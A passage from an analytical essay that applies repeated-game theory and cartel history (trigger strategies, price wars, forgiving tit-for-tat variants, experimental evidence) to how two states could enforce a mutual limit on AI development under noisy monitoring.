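The states would like to make punishment as mild as possible while still deterring cheating. The mildest sufficient punishment costs exactly K = 0.5/(d - a). A compliant state suffers it with probability a in each period of restraint, so its average payoff is 1 - aK. Dividing the top and bottom of aK by a gives the best value that the states can attain:

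1 - 0.5/(likelihood ratio - 1)

In the running example, this is 1 - 0.5/9, or about 0.94. One period of racing is too short and two are a little longer than necessary, so two periods give a slightly lower value, 0.92. The states could close the gap by racing for one period after an alarm and using a public lottery to add a second period about one time in three. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe another version, in which an alarm usually has no consequences but occasionally leads to permanent punishment. In the running example, the chance of permanent racing would have to be about 13%, and the value would again be 0.94. According to the slides, a scheme of this type is the best possible if both players must always act alike.

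The discount factor doesn't appear in the formula, which is surprising because patient players usually find it easier to cooperate. More patient states do need fewer periods of racing as punishment. With a detection rate of 0.15, the punishment has to last thirteen periods if the discount factor is 0.9 but only seven if it is 0.99. The value they keep is about 0.75 in both cases. A patient state gives more weight to each future period of racing, so a shorter punishment deters it, but each period of racing after a false alarm also hurts it more. Whatever the state's patience, the punishment has to impose a loss of 0.5/(d - a), and a compliant state still suffers that loss whenever a false alarm occurs.

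Patience does lower the minimum detection rate, from 0.131 at a discount factor of 0.9 to about 0.080 at 0.99. But an agreement with a detection rate just above this lower minimum is worth very little, since the states would spend most of their time racing.

*An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) shows a similar loss in a different setting. Two partners share equally the proceeds of a project that either succeeds or fails. More effort makes success more likely, but neither partner can see how hard the other works. In one version of the example, each partner would average about 0.36 if both chose the best joint effort, and 0.27 if each pursued only its own interest in a single round. If the partners discount the future even slightly, no equilibrium of the repeated game gives them an average above 0.30. They can reach the full value only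 if they don't discount the future at all.

One explanation for the loss is that a player whose actions are hard to see must be rewarded after good results as well as punished after bad ones. If only one player is hard to monitor, the reward can come out of the other's share. If both are, each needs a reward at the same time, and neither can be rewarded from the other's share. The loss therefore comes from both players being hard to monitor, and two governments could in principle avoid it if one of them were completely transparent.

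They could also reduce the loss if alarms revealed who had cheated. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) explains in its review of earlier work that patient players can sustain any reasonable division of payoffs if the public signal distinguishes one player's cheating from another's. The innocent side can then gain from the punishment, for example by racing for a year while the accused holds back, so less is wasted. A market price cannot identify which firm in a cartel cheated, but a hidden data centre in Inner Mongolia would almost certainly implicate China rather than the United States. For alarms of that kind, the formula probably overstates the loss. The accused state would still have to accept a one-sided punishment, perhaps for something it had not done.

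More accurate monitoring remains the surest remedy. Raising the likelihood ratio from 10 to 20 cuts the unavoidable loss from about 0.056 to 0.026. The loss is the same for a given ratio whether the improvement comes from catching more violations or from clearing up more false alarms.

The states can also make the agreement less tempting to break. Green and Porter note that a cartel does best if it gives up some profit in normal times, because a less ambitious quota allows shorter or rarer price wars. Suppose a looser limit on AI lowered the payoff from mutual restraint from 1 to 0.95 but cut the gain from cheating from 0.5 to 0.2. With a likelihood ratio of 3, the best attainable value would be 0.95 - 0.2/2 = 0.85, compared with 0.75 under the strict limit. These payoffs are invented, but weak monitoring is a reason to prefer a modest limit that the states can enforce.

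### Rare alarms and severe punishments

The alarm in these calculations is either on or off. Real evidence varies in strength, so governments would have to decide how much evidence should trigger a punishment. According to the theory, they should not match the severity of the punishment to the strength of the evidence, though they might be inclined to.

Suppose the running example has two kinds of alarm. Strong evidence appears in 30% of periods with cheating and 1% of periods without, so it is thirty times as likely when a state cheats. Weak evidence appears in 20% and 4%, so it is only five times as likely. If the states race for two periods after either kind, they keep 0.92, as before. If they ignore weak evidence and race for three periods after strong evidence, cheating is still not worthwhile, and they keep about 0.98.

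Punishing on weak evidence is an inefficient way to deter cheating. For each unit of punishment that falls on compliant states, it imposes 4 units on cheats, while punishing on strong evidence imposes 29. The states should therefore punish only on strong evidence, unless the harshest punishment they can threaten is not enough to deter cheating, in which case they should also punish on weak evidence.

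Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, proved that the firms in the Green-Porter cartel can do as well as possible with only two levels of output and a rule that sorts prices into two groups. After a price in one group, the firms continue with the best self-enforcing arrangement, and after a price in the other, they switch to the worst one. They don't need anything in between. Pearce explains in a survey, excerpted in *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2005), that punishing a wider range of prices more mildly would mean relying on evidence that is worse at telling good behaviour from bad.

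In the AI game, the worst self-enforcing arrangement is permanent racing, because a state can always guarantee itself at least 0 by racing. The theory therefore favours permanent racing after extremely strong evidence and no reaction to anything else. According to Pearce's survey, Porter likewise found in 1983 that a cartel often does best if its price wars never end. Permanent punishment kept only 0.69 in the running example because innocent states had a fixed 5% chance of setting off the alarm, whereas Porter's firms could lower the trigger price until a false alarm became very unlikely.

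*Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1990) extended the result to games in which the players differ from each other, as the United States and China do. The method works one period at a time, treating each player's future as a reward or penalty that depends on the signal. Each promised future must itself be something that the players would carry out. Designing an endless agreement then means choosing which future should follow each possible signal.

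Governments would be unwise to copy the extreme version. Suppose some kind of evidence had a 6% chance of appearing after cheating and a 0.05% chance after compliance. Responding to it with permanent racing would deter cheating, and the states would keep more than 0.99. But a 0.05% chance every six months means one false alarm in a thousand years on average, and the whole agreement would depend on an estimate that nobody could check. The more modest lesson, that states should ignore weak signs and respond firmly to strong ones, requires much less precision.

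States could also wait for stronger evidence to accumulate before punishing. Capitaine and colleagues studied players who repeatedly test whether their opponents' past behaviour fits the agreement, and who punish permanently once the test rejects compliance. One test keeps the chance of ever punishing a compliant player below a chosen level, even over an unlimited time, but it protects only against a cheat that behaves the same way in every round. Another test, applied to the record in blocks of fixed length, deters any pattern of cheating but cannot keep the risk of a false punishment below a chosen level for the whole game.

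The running example has the same difficulty. Suppose the states raced permanently after alarms in two consecutive periods. False punishments would be rare, and a state that cheated for years would almost certainly be punished. But a state that cheated once, after a period without an alarm, would raise its chance of punishment by only 0.45 × 0.05, or about 2 percentage points. Permanent racing would reduce its payoff by at most 10, so it would gain 0.5 from cheating and expect to lose less than 0.23. Waiting for more evidence is therefore safer against a lasting violation, such as a secret data centre, than against a single forbidden training run.

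### What the model assumes

Green and Porter described their assumptions as quite restrictive, even for cartels. Three of them matter most for AI.

All the firms see the same price and know the trigger in advance, so they all know when a price war begins and ends. States would need something equivalent, such as a monitoring body that publishes its findings and a written rule for what counts as an alarm. Secret intelligence reports would not be enough. Green and Porter accept that firms could in theory arrive at a trigger scheme without talking, but think an explicit agreement is more natural because the scheme is complicated. The United States and China would have even more to settle than firms do.

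The model also assumes that the firms play the same game repeatedly. Demand varies from week to week, but the odds of low demand don't change, so the firms can learn how often the price falls by chance and use that to set the trigger. AI development changes quickly. Better algorithms make small sites more useful, which raises the payoff from cheating and lowers the chance of detecting it. A punishment that deterred cheating this year might be too weak next year, so the states would have to keep revising the agreement. If an alarm occurred only every ten years, they would also have few to learn from.

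With perfect monitoring, making players more patient has the same effect as letting them act more often or receive reports sooner. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) proved in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* that these changes have different effects when monitoring is imperfect, so moving the discount factor closer to 1 does not correctly model quicker monitoring.

The assumption that fits AI worst is that gains from cheating are reversible. A firm that exceeds its quota earns extra profit for a few weeks, and then the price war puts it back on the same footing as everyone else. In the running example, a cheat gets 1.5 for six months and then returns to the same game. A state that used those six months to build a decisive military advantage would not have to return to it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this possibility for two governments that each choose whether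 to pause or advance an AI programme. If one completes a breakout before the other detects it and responds, the game ends and no punishment can follow. Lengthening the punishment from two periods to thirteen, or to forever, would not help deter a government that expected to finish first.

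## What cartel records show about enforcement on noisy evidence

Green and Porter predict that price wars will follow events that look like cheating and end with a return to high prices, and that no firm will actually cheat. Economists have tested these predictions on an American railway cartel whose weekly records survive. In other cartels, members investigated their suspicions or compensated each other instead of starting a price war.

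### The Joint Executive Committee

From 1880 to 1886, when American law still allowed cartels, three to five railways divided the grain traffic from Chicago to the East Coast through a cartel called the Joint Executive Committee. It set an official rate that averaged about 25 cents per 100 pounds. The economist Glenn Ellison explains in *14.271 F22 Lecture 15*, an MIT lecture, that the cartel's manager, Albert Fink, hired people to count the wagons leaving Chicago. Each railway therefore knew how much grain the others carried, but not whether they were secretly giving discounts. A railway with unusually heavy traffic might have cut its rate or just been lucky.

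The official rate sometimes collapsed, in one case from 35 cents to 16 within a week, and the cost of running trains could not have halved that quickly. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested whether the railways had switched between cooperation and price wars, or whether changes in demand and costs could explain the rates. He had the rate and the tonnage for 328 weeks, and he knew when ice had closed the Great Lakes to ships. The ice raised demand for rail transport without changing its cost, so he could use it to estimate how the rate depended on traffic volume. He then compared a model in which the railways always set their markup the same way with one in which they used a high markup in some weeks and a low one in others.

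The model with two markups fitted much better. Porter's method, which Lee and Porter (1984) describe, estimates how likely each week is to belong to a price war, without requiring a list of price-war weeks in advance. It classified 246 weeks as cooperative and 82 as price war, with average rates of about 28 and 16 cents respectively.

A method that sorts weeks partly by price will tend to find a price difference between the groups, so outside evidence is important. Newspapers reported price wars in 125 weeks, many more than Porter estimated, and rates were about 46% higher in the other weeks than in those weeks, after allowing for other influences. *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) finds a closer match to Porter's estimates in an 1893 Senate report, which shows when the cartel departed from the rate that railways were supposed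 to charge. By that measure, the cartel cooperated for 251 weeks, and the yearly totals are close to Porter's in most years.

Switching between two markups doesn't prove that the railways followed a trigger strategy, because a cartel that kept collapsing for other reasons would show the same pattern. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, therefore studied what came before the price wars. Ellison estimated that a cooperative week had about a 97% chance of being followed by another, and that a price war had about a 7% chance of ending in any given week, so the wars were long, as the theory predicts.

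Ellison then tested whether price wars were more likely after signs that might have made Fink suspicious, such as one railway carrying an unusually large or small share of the grain, or total traffic being unexpectedly heavy. They were somewhat more likely after one railway had a large share or total traffic was heavy, but the effects were barely statistically significant. The effects were also too small to deter cheating, since a railway that cheated would have raised the chance of a price war by only a few percentage points.

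Fink may have been too slow to start price wars, or he may have relied on signs that Ellison's data do not capture. With only eight to eleven price wars, it is hard to tell which. Ellison also found periods of suspiciously heavy traffic that suggest secret discounts. If the railways were cheating, the threat of a price war did not work as well as Green and Porter's model assumes.

Mariuzzo and Walsh found better evidence that bad luck set off price wars. They compared the prices at which New York traders agreed to buy grain for later delivery with the prices at the time of delivery. The cartel tended to break down after grain prices had differed from what traders expected, while unusual market shares had no such effect. These price wars look like responses to false alarms, since no member caused the shock.

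The cartel recovered from its price wars, at least until 1886. Ellison estimates that in cooperative weeks its rates were close to what a monopolist would have charged, so each member had a lot to gain from undercutting them. According to *The JEC Revisited*, however, the cartel was at best partially successful. A cartel of express companies, all of which were creditors, had no breakdowns in the same period, and the article suggests the railways' heavy debts made their agreement less stable.

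### Sugar refiners who investigated first

The Sugar Institute, founded in December 1927, had fourteen members that together refined nearly all the cane sugar in the United States. Louis Placé, a vice president of the member firm McCahan, wrote more than 500 pages of notes on its meetings in 1929 and 1930. He circulated them to only about six colleagues, so they are unusually frank.

The Sugar Institute's members agreed on rules that made secret discounts easier to detect, rather than fixing prices directly. Each refiner had to publish its prices and offer every customer the same terms. The Institute banned quantity discounts and long-term contracts, and members had to report sales of damaged sugar, because a refiner could sell good sugar cheaply by calling it damaged. The rules could hurt customers. Large buyers in Buffalo preferred delivery by barge, but the Institute forbade it because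 barge freight offered another way to hide a discount.

A refiner that suspected another of cheating usually raised the accusation at a meeting, where the accused could reply. Sometimes the evidence was wrong. One investigator reported a concession on a single barrel of caked sugar as one on a much larger quantity of powdered sugar. Another produced an invoice that seemed to show the refiner Godchaux selling to a prohibited broker. Placé examined it and attributed the apparent sale to a quirk in Godchaux's bookkeeping, and the Institute told all the members about the error. The refiners rarely inferred cheating from changes in market share, which they considered weaker evidence than an investigation.

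A refiner that had cheated once typically admitted the violation, made an excuse or blamed its broker, and then stopped, and the others did not retaliate. They responded to open or persistent violations by matching them. For example, if one refiner cut its freight rates, the rest made the same cut. They abandoned the rules, or threatened to, only in the South, where firms had broken many rules at once. Members could have used the weekly meetings to bargain their way out of punishment, but Placé's notes contain no example of this.

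Collusion was still profitable. After the Sugar Institute opened, the gap between the price of refined sugar and the cost of the raw sugar in it widened by 20 to 25 cents per 100 pounds, and the refiners' markup more than doubled. Unlike the firms in Green and Porter's model, which punish the innocent so that nobody cheats, the refiners tolerated some cheating so that they would punish fewer innocent firms. They could do this because their investigators gave them better evidence than a market price would have, and most individual violations were small. The Institute lasted until the Supreme Court ruled against its practices in 1936.

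### Compensation instead of price wars

Some cartels made members that sold too much compensate the rest. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes how five producers of lysine, an additive in animal feed, did this until 1995. Each had a yearly sales quota, and a manager at the Japanese company Ajinomoto collected monthly sales reports from all of them. A company that exceeded its quota had to buy lysine from those that had sold too little. Producers of citric acid and vitamins had similar schemes. At one meeting in 1991, the citric acid cartel decided that one member had to buy 7,000 tons from another.

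Compensation wastes less than a price war, but it gives every firm a reason to underreport its sales. The citric acid producers had independent Swiss auditors check the figures. The lysine cartel also used auditors, but Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons from them.

Harrington and Skrzypacz show how self-reported sales can support an agreement even though firms can hide sales. In their model, the cartel is more likely to collapse when total reported sales are low, so a firm that hides sales pays less compensation but puts the agreement at risk. Weak demand also lowers total sales, so a cartel whose members report honestly sometimes collapses too. As in Green and Porter's model, some of the loss from these collapses remains however patient the firms are.

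The scheme works only if demand is fairly steady. If three firms face demand that is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range, the highest possible demand must be less than three times the lowest. With four firms, it must be less than twice the lowest.

The reports and payments in this model match the cartel records well, but there is little evidence that real cartels discussed when they would collapse. The International Steel Agreement of 1926 fined a country $4 for every ton above its quota and paid it $2 for every ton below, but did not specify what would happen if a country refused to pay.

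### How long cartels last

In *What Determines Cartel Success?*, a survey of earlier research, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) concluded that many cartels survive. Cheating sometimes breaks cartels up, but they have more trouble with new competitors and with adjusting their agreements when conditions change. Their earlier draft (2004) put the average life of recent international cartels at just under six years. Zhou's *Evaluating Leniency* gives an average of eight years for the international cartels of the 1990s that Levenstein and Suslow studied later. Both averages come mostly from cartels that the authorities caught, which may not be typical.

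Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, distinguished cartels that competition authorities ended from those that collapsed on their own, for example because members defected or quarrelled. Cartels with a compensation scheme were less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse on their own. This conflicts with Green and Porter's view that occasional price wars are part of a healthy cartel. But retaliation may not have caused these collapses, because cartels that were already failing probably had more cheating to punish. Levenstein, in *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, found that imperfect monitoring caused only some of the price wars in the bromine industry before the First World War.

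The surveys also support the theory's claim that patience helps cooperation. In *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (2015), Levenstein and Suslow found that more than 500 cartels prosecuted by the US government since 1961 were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high. High interest rates presumably make firms care less about future profits. A government facing an election or a military crisis might likewise care less about the long-term benefits of restraint.

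### What changes when the members are states

The railway data cover 328 weeks, and economists still cannot say for certain what set off the price wars. A government deciding every six months whether to keep to a limit on AI would take 164 years to make that many decisions. Two governments would therefore do better to test their monitoring methods in advance, on sites whose activities they already knew, than to rely on experience.

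Secret AI development leaves fewer traces in the market than a secret discount. A customer who gets a discount can tell a competitor, and the competitor may notice that it has lost business. A forbidden training run needs no customer, and a rival state may lose nothing visible until the other state uses the model. The nearest equivalents to customers are chip suppliers and employees, who may know about a project but have less reason to tell the rival.

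Governments could still copy the sugar refiners by writing rules that make violations easier to recognise. They could require all large clusters to operate at registered sites and keep military computing in separate buildings from commercial computing. Such rules would forbid some harmless activity and make computing more expensive, but they would give inspectors fewer innocent anomalies to explain. Most modern cartels must hide their meetings and records from the authorities, whereas a treaty body could work openly and revise the rules as the technology changed.

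Compensation could help if it were clear which state each alarm implicated. Suppose each state faces the error rates of the running example, and a suspected state pays the other in the next period instead of both racing. A payment of 1.24 would deter cheating, because 0.45 × 0.9 × 1.24 is about 0.5. Two honest states would pay each other equally often, so each would keep an average of 1, compared with 0.92 if they raced for a year after every alarm. A state would lose by refusing to pay if that ended the agreement, since future restraint is worth 10. But the payment is more than a state gains from six months of restraint, and it would go to the state's main rival.

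Governments would struggle to justify such payments in cash. They could instead give a state that used too much computing power at a declared site a smaller allowance in the next period. That would resemble the citric acid scheme, in which a company that oversold one year had to buy from the others the next. A smaller allowance would not work for a hidden project, because nobody would know how large the excess was and the state would keep whatever it had learned.

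The refiners' practice of investigating before retaliating suits AI better, if inspectors can act quickly. Like the refiners, governments could also overlook minor violations that had stopped, such as a late report or a small overrun at a declared site. They could not safely overlook a secret training run far above the limit, even if it had stopped.

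## Forgiveness after a false alarm

The punishment phases described so far require both states to recognise the same alarm and race for the same number of periods. Governments without such a rule might use tit-for-tat instead, where each shows restraint in the first period and then copies whatever its rival seems to have done in the previous one.

Tit-for-tat became famous around 1980, when it won two tournaments in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod had computer programs play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the 63 programs from the second tournament and ran it again 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, and a similar program with extra rules for escaping cycles of retaliation won most of the others. But Axelrod's programs always had accurate information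 about their opponents' moves. When Knight and colleagues added errors, several lesser-known entries did well.

### How one mistake echoes

Suppose the United States and China both use tit-for-tat, and the United States wrongly concludes that China has raced. In the next period the United States races while China, which has seen nothing wrong, holds back. China then copies the American move and races, while the United States, having seen China hold back, returns to restraint. The two states swap roles every six months, and each alternates between payoffs of 1.5 and -0.5. Each averages 0.5 instead of 1, although both would prefer to stop.

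Only another mistake can end this feud, and it may leave both states racing. If mistakes are equally likely in either direction, the states eventually spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible combinations of moves. Their long-run average payoff is again (1 + 1.5 - 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.5. Making mistakes rarer doesn't raise this average, because feuds then start less often but last longer. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low error rates.

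The result depends on which errors occur. With the running example's rates, a state would miss half of its rival's retaliation, so feuds would die out quickly and the average would be about 0.91. But a state that retaliates usually wants its rival to notice. If states always notice open racing and the only errors are false alarms, the first false alarm starts a feud and the next leaves both states racing for good.

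### Four ways to end a feud

A false alarm is an error of perception. States can also make errors of action, for example when a company starts a forbidden training run without telling its government, and these need a different remedy.

Generous tit-for-tat works for both sides. A state using it always answers restraint with restraint, and sometimes shows restraint even after an apparent violation. Eventually one side chooses not to strike back, and the cycle of retaliation ends.

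There is a limit to how generous a state can be. Suppose it sees every violation and forgives each one with probability q. A rival that races once gains 0.5 immediately. With probability 1 - q it faces retaliation in the next period, which lowers its payoff from 1 to -0.5. Racing doesn't pay if:

(1 - q) × δ × 1.5 ≥ 0.5

If the discount factor δ is close to 1, the state can forgive up to two-thirds of violations. If δ is 0.9, it can forgive up to 63%. A state that forgave 80% would give its rival a reason to race all the time, because the rival would get 1.5 in four periods out of five and average 1.2, more than it gets from mutual restraint.

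States can forgive fewer alarms when detection is imperfect. Cheating then raises the chance of an alarm by only d - a, so the left side of the condition has to be multiplied by that difference. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, derive a condition of this type for players who each see only their own signal. Under this condition, a state in the running example can forgive about 18% of alarms. With much better monitoring, such as errors of 5% in each direction, two states could forgive 59% and would average 0.97.

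Molander had already shown that some unconditional generosity repairs tit-for-tat without exposing a player to exploitation. In 1992 the biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated a population in which successful strategies spread and players made random errors. The philosopher Patrick Grim recounts that generous tit-for-tat eventually prevailed, rather than tit-for-tat itself.

Under contrite tit-for-tat, by contrast, a state that has raced without cause accepts one period of retaliation and does not retaliate in turn. This deals well with errors of action. If a Chinese company broke the limit, Beijing could admit it, hold back while the United States raced for six months, and then expect both to resume restraint. A state that cheated and called it an accident would lose overall, since it would gain 0.5 and then suffer a loss worth 1.35 today.

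Contrition fails after a false alarm. The accuser thinks its retaliation was justified, and the accused knows that it wasn't. Each regards the other's next move as unprovoked, so both keep racing. Cooperation can resume if the accuser discovers its mistake, for example when inspectors clear the suspected site, and accepts a period of retaliation.

A state using tit-for-two-tats races only after two apparent violations in a row, so isolated errors of either kind are harmless. If false alarms occur in 5% of periods, two in a row will begin only about once in 400 periods. But a rival that knows the rule can race every second period without setting off retaliation. Its average payoff would be 1.25, and its victim's 0.25. *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise* (Timmermans, 2021) describes this as a general problem, in that the most forgiving strategies tend to do best under noise but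 are also easier to exploit.

The fourth remedy is win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov. A state repeats its last move if its payoff was good (1 or 1.5 in the running example) and changes it if the payoff was bad (0 or -0.5). Suppose one state races by mistake. It gets 1.5 and races again, while the other gets -0.5 and switches to racing. Both now get 0, so both switch back to restraint. A false alarm leads to the same sequence, one period later.

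A state using this strategy keeps giving a determined racer new chances. *The Pavlov Strategy* points out that the strategy cooperates half the time with an opponent that never does. In the running example, the victim would average -0.25 and the racer 0.75. The racer would do better under mutual restraint, so the strategy still deters a state that thinks ahead, but it protects badly against one that will race regardless. Governments would also have to know within six months whether the last period had gone well for them, and they might not.

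### Tournaments and experiments with errors

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared three of these remedies in tournaments and in simulations where successful strategies became more common. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against opponents that had not adapted to errors. Contrite tit-for-tat did even better once opponents had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without letting others exploit it. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust. All the errors were mistakes in carrying out moves, which contrition handles well. Contrite tit-for-tat would have done much worse if the errors had been false alarms.

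People who play such games for money also become more forgiving when errors are possible. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, recruited 384 participants at Harvard to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against each other. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In the main treatments, a computer changed each intended move into its opposite with probability 1/8. Players knew when this had happened to their own move but not to their partner's. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the treatment. In the running example, a state that shows restraint loses 0.5 and its rival gains 1.5. The gain is three times the loss, which falls between the ratios in the two highest treatments, 2.5 and 4.

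In the 8-point setting without errors, players who had always cooperated kept cooperating after their partner's first defection 42% of the time. They did so 77% of the time at an error rate of 1/16 and 66% of the time at 1/8. Many told the researchers that they had assumed the first defection was an accident. Players also returned to cooperation after punishing more often with errors (47% of the time at 1/16 and 32% at 1/8) than without them (19%). Overall cooperation was about the same at an error rate of 1/16 (82%) as with no errors (78%), but it fell to 59% at 1/8.

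Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that, against the mix of strategies people used in the 8-point setting, the lenient strategy tit-for-two-tats would earn about 29.7 points per game and constant defection 21.0. Even so, an estimated 23% of participants defected constantly, perhaps because people who never tried cooperating never learned that it earned more. FORRT's page on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* records a successful replication in 2016.

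The participants rarely took advantage of each other's leniency. In the 8-point setting, players who defected once at the start and then played tit-for-two-tats would have earned 0.2% more than anyone did, but nobody seems to have tried it. Where cooperation was worth less, the best exploitative strategy of this kind would have beaten the best cooperative one by about 5%. Students in a 90-minute session may not notice such an opportunity, but an intelligence agency that has watched its rival for years is more likely to.

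Fudenberg and colleagues also found no sign of win-stay, lose-shift, even in the setting where it would have been an equilibrium. *The Pavlov Strategy* cites a 1996 experiment in which 70% of players seemed to use something like it. But those players rarely made the strategy's most distinctive move, cooperating after both sides had defected, so Fudenberg and colleagues think their behaviour looks more like permanent retaliation. People seem to find it odd to return to restraint because both sides have just raced, and governments would probably find such a policy hard to defend.

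*Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009) describes an experiment that is closer to a false alarm than the later Harvard one, where the partner really did lose points when a move was changed. Players couldn't see each other's moves. Instead, both saw the same number, which included a random error and averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had defected and 16 if both had. The game continued with probability 0.9 after each round. Payoffs in the table are scaled so that 1 means constant cooperation and 0 means constant defection. The theoretical maximum is the highest payoff that self-interested players could sustain if both follow the same rule based on the number.

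| Typical size (standard deviation) of the error | Theoretical maximum | Observed average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 1.4 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 5.7 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 14.1 | 0 | 0.47 |

Payoffs fell as the signal got worse, but much more gradually than the theory predicts. At the highest error, the signal was almost useless and players still got 0.47. They got 0.42 when they changed partners after every round and could not retaliate, so some of this cooperation did not depend on the threat of punishment. It may reflect ordinary decency or small stakes, and a treaty between nuclear powers should not rely on either.

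Most of the participants' behaviour fitted a rule of cooperating if the latest number was above some threshold and defecting otherwise. This is close to a trigger strategy with a short memory.

The 2015 experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues varied what 206 players could see of each other's moves. Noisy signals were wrong 10% of the time. In the last four games, players cooperated in 46% of rounds if they saw each other's moves perfectly, 58% if they both saw the same noisy signals, and 46% if each saw only a private noisy signal about the other. Players who had just cooperated and then received a bad signal cooperated again 41% of the time with perfect information, 55% with public signals and 47% with private ones. The published version, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), concluded that players reduced the harm from noise by changing their strategies. That is encouraging for two states trying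 to keep to a limit, though the players, unlike rival states, could start afresh with a new partner after each game.

### Reciprocity between states

Political scientists applied these ideas to governments in the 1980s. Jonathan Bendor pointed out that Axelrod's case for reciprocity assumed that each side could see what the other had done, and he studied what happens when random disturbances interfere. He and two colleagues later ran a tournament with noise. Tit-for-tat did rather poorly, and the effective strategies were generous, meaning they cooperated more than their partners did.

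States can apply this kind of generosity by degrees. Suppose a state wrongly believes that its rival has exceeded a computing limit by 10%, and responds by exceeding the limit by 10% itself. If both sides match each other exactly, the 10% excess passes back and forth forever. If each responds with only four-fifths of the excess it sees, the excess shrinks to 8%, then 6.4%, and falls below 1% after eleven replies. With six-month reporting periods, that would take more than five years, so faster reporting would shorten the recovery considerably.

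George Downs and David Rocke studied arms races in which each state has only rough intelligence estimates of the other's weapons. If a state matches every apparent increase, errors in the estimates can drive both arsenals up. They recommended ignoring small apparent increases and responding to larger ones. Because of the same uncertainty, a rival may also never notice a conciliatory gesture, such as quietly building slightly fewer weapons than expected. A government that wanted to end a feud over AI by holding back would have to do so visibly, for example by closing a large training site and letting inspectors see that it was idle.

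In the 1990s Downs and Rocke made a related argument about trade agreements. Governments sometimes come under sudden domestic pressure to break a trade rule. If the penalty is always severe, they may refuse to sign, or leave the agreement when the pressure comes. A moderate penalty lets a government break the rule, accept the penalty and return to compliance. An agreement limiting AI development could use moderate penalties for minor breaches, but not for a large secret training run.

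### When leniency invites probing

If a government lets some alarms pass, its rival has a reason to test how many. The condition for deterring such tests is the same as for punishment phases. The chance of punishment after a violation must exceed the chance after compliance by at least 0.5 divided by the loss from the punishment.

For tit-for-tat in the running example, the punishment lowers a cheating state's payoff by 1.35, so the gap has to be at least 37 percentage points. If both states race for two periods, the loss rises to about 1.6 and the gap can fall to 31 points. With permanent racing, the loss is 8.5 and a gap of 6 points is enough. The next table shows the most alarms that a state can forgive at each gap.

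| Response to an alarm | Share of alarms forgiven | Chance of punishment after a violation | Chance of punishment after compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accuser races for one period | 18% | 41% | 4% |
| Both race for two periods | 31% | 34% | 3% |
| Both race permanently | 87% | 7% | 0.7% |

All three rules give each state an average of 0.94, counted from the start of the agreement. A government that wants to forgive most alarms therefore has to threaten something terrible after the few it doesn't forgive. The advantage of the mildest response is that each state can carry it out on its own evidence, without agreeing with its rival that an alarm has occurred.

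Because the detection rate is uncertain, a government should stay well below these limits. If the true rate were 0.4, a single period of retaliation would not deter cheating even if the government never forgave.

A government that always excuses a first offence lets every rival cheat once without punishment. If it forgives at random instead, a rival faces the same odds each time and learns nothing useful from getting away with a test violation. Ministers could hardly admit to choosing at random whether to retaliate against China, but they could base the decision on how clear the evidence is. A rival that can't predict how clear that evidence will be faces much the same uncertainty.

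## When each side holds different evidence

The members of a Green-Porter cartel can begin a price war together because they all see the price fall. Two governments watching each other's AI programmes would usually see different things. An American analyst might mistake a Chinese warehouse for a secret data centre, and Beijing would not know about the report. If Washington responded by racing, Beijing would see its rival break the limit for no apparent reason.

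### An alarm that only one side sees

Suppose each state monitors the other separately, with the running example's error rates, and their errors are independent. If both comply, there is a 9.5% chance per period that exactly one sees an alarm and a 0.25% chance that both do.

Suppose Washington gets a false alarm, Beijing gets none, and Washington races in the next period. Beijing's monitors have an even chance of noticing. If they do, Beijing's own alarm may be false, Washington may be cheating, or Washington may be retaliating for something Beijing did not do. If Beijing had put the chance of deliberate cheating in that period at 5%, it should now give these explanations probabilities of about 48%, 27% and 25%. Washington doesn't know whether Beijing noticed, so if Beijing races next, Washington cannot tell whether Beijing is retaliating or continuing the cheating Washington thought it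 had already seen. Both may still want the limit to last, but neither can be sure that the other does.

Washington would do better to ignore its alarm. If each state's rule is to race for one period after an alarm, and this is enough to deter cheating, Washington can infer that Beijing complied. A cartel member that infers no one cheated still fights the price war because it expects the others to fight, but Washington expects Beijing to hold back. By racing, Washington would gain 0.5 but raise the chance of Chinese retaliation by 45 percentage points. Retaliation would reduce Washington's payoff by 1.35, so the expected loss is about 0.61, which exceeds the gain. Beijing cannot distinguish a state that punishes on private evidence from a state that cheats, so a threat strong enough to deter cheating also deters punishment. Yet if Washington never acts on its alarms, Beijing can cheat without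 being punished.

### Ways out in theory

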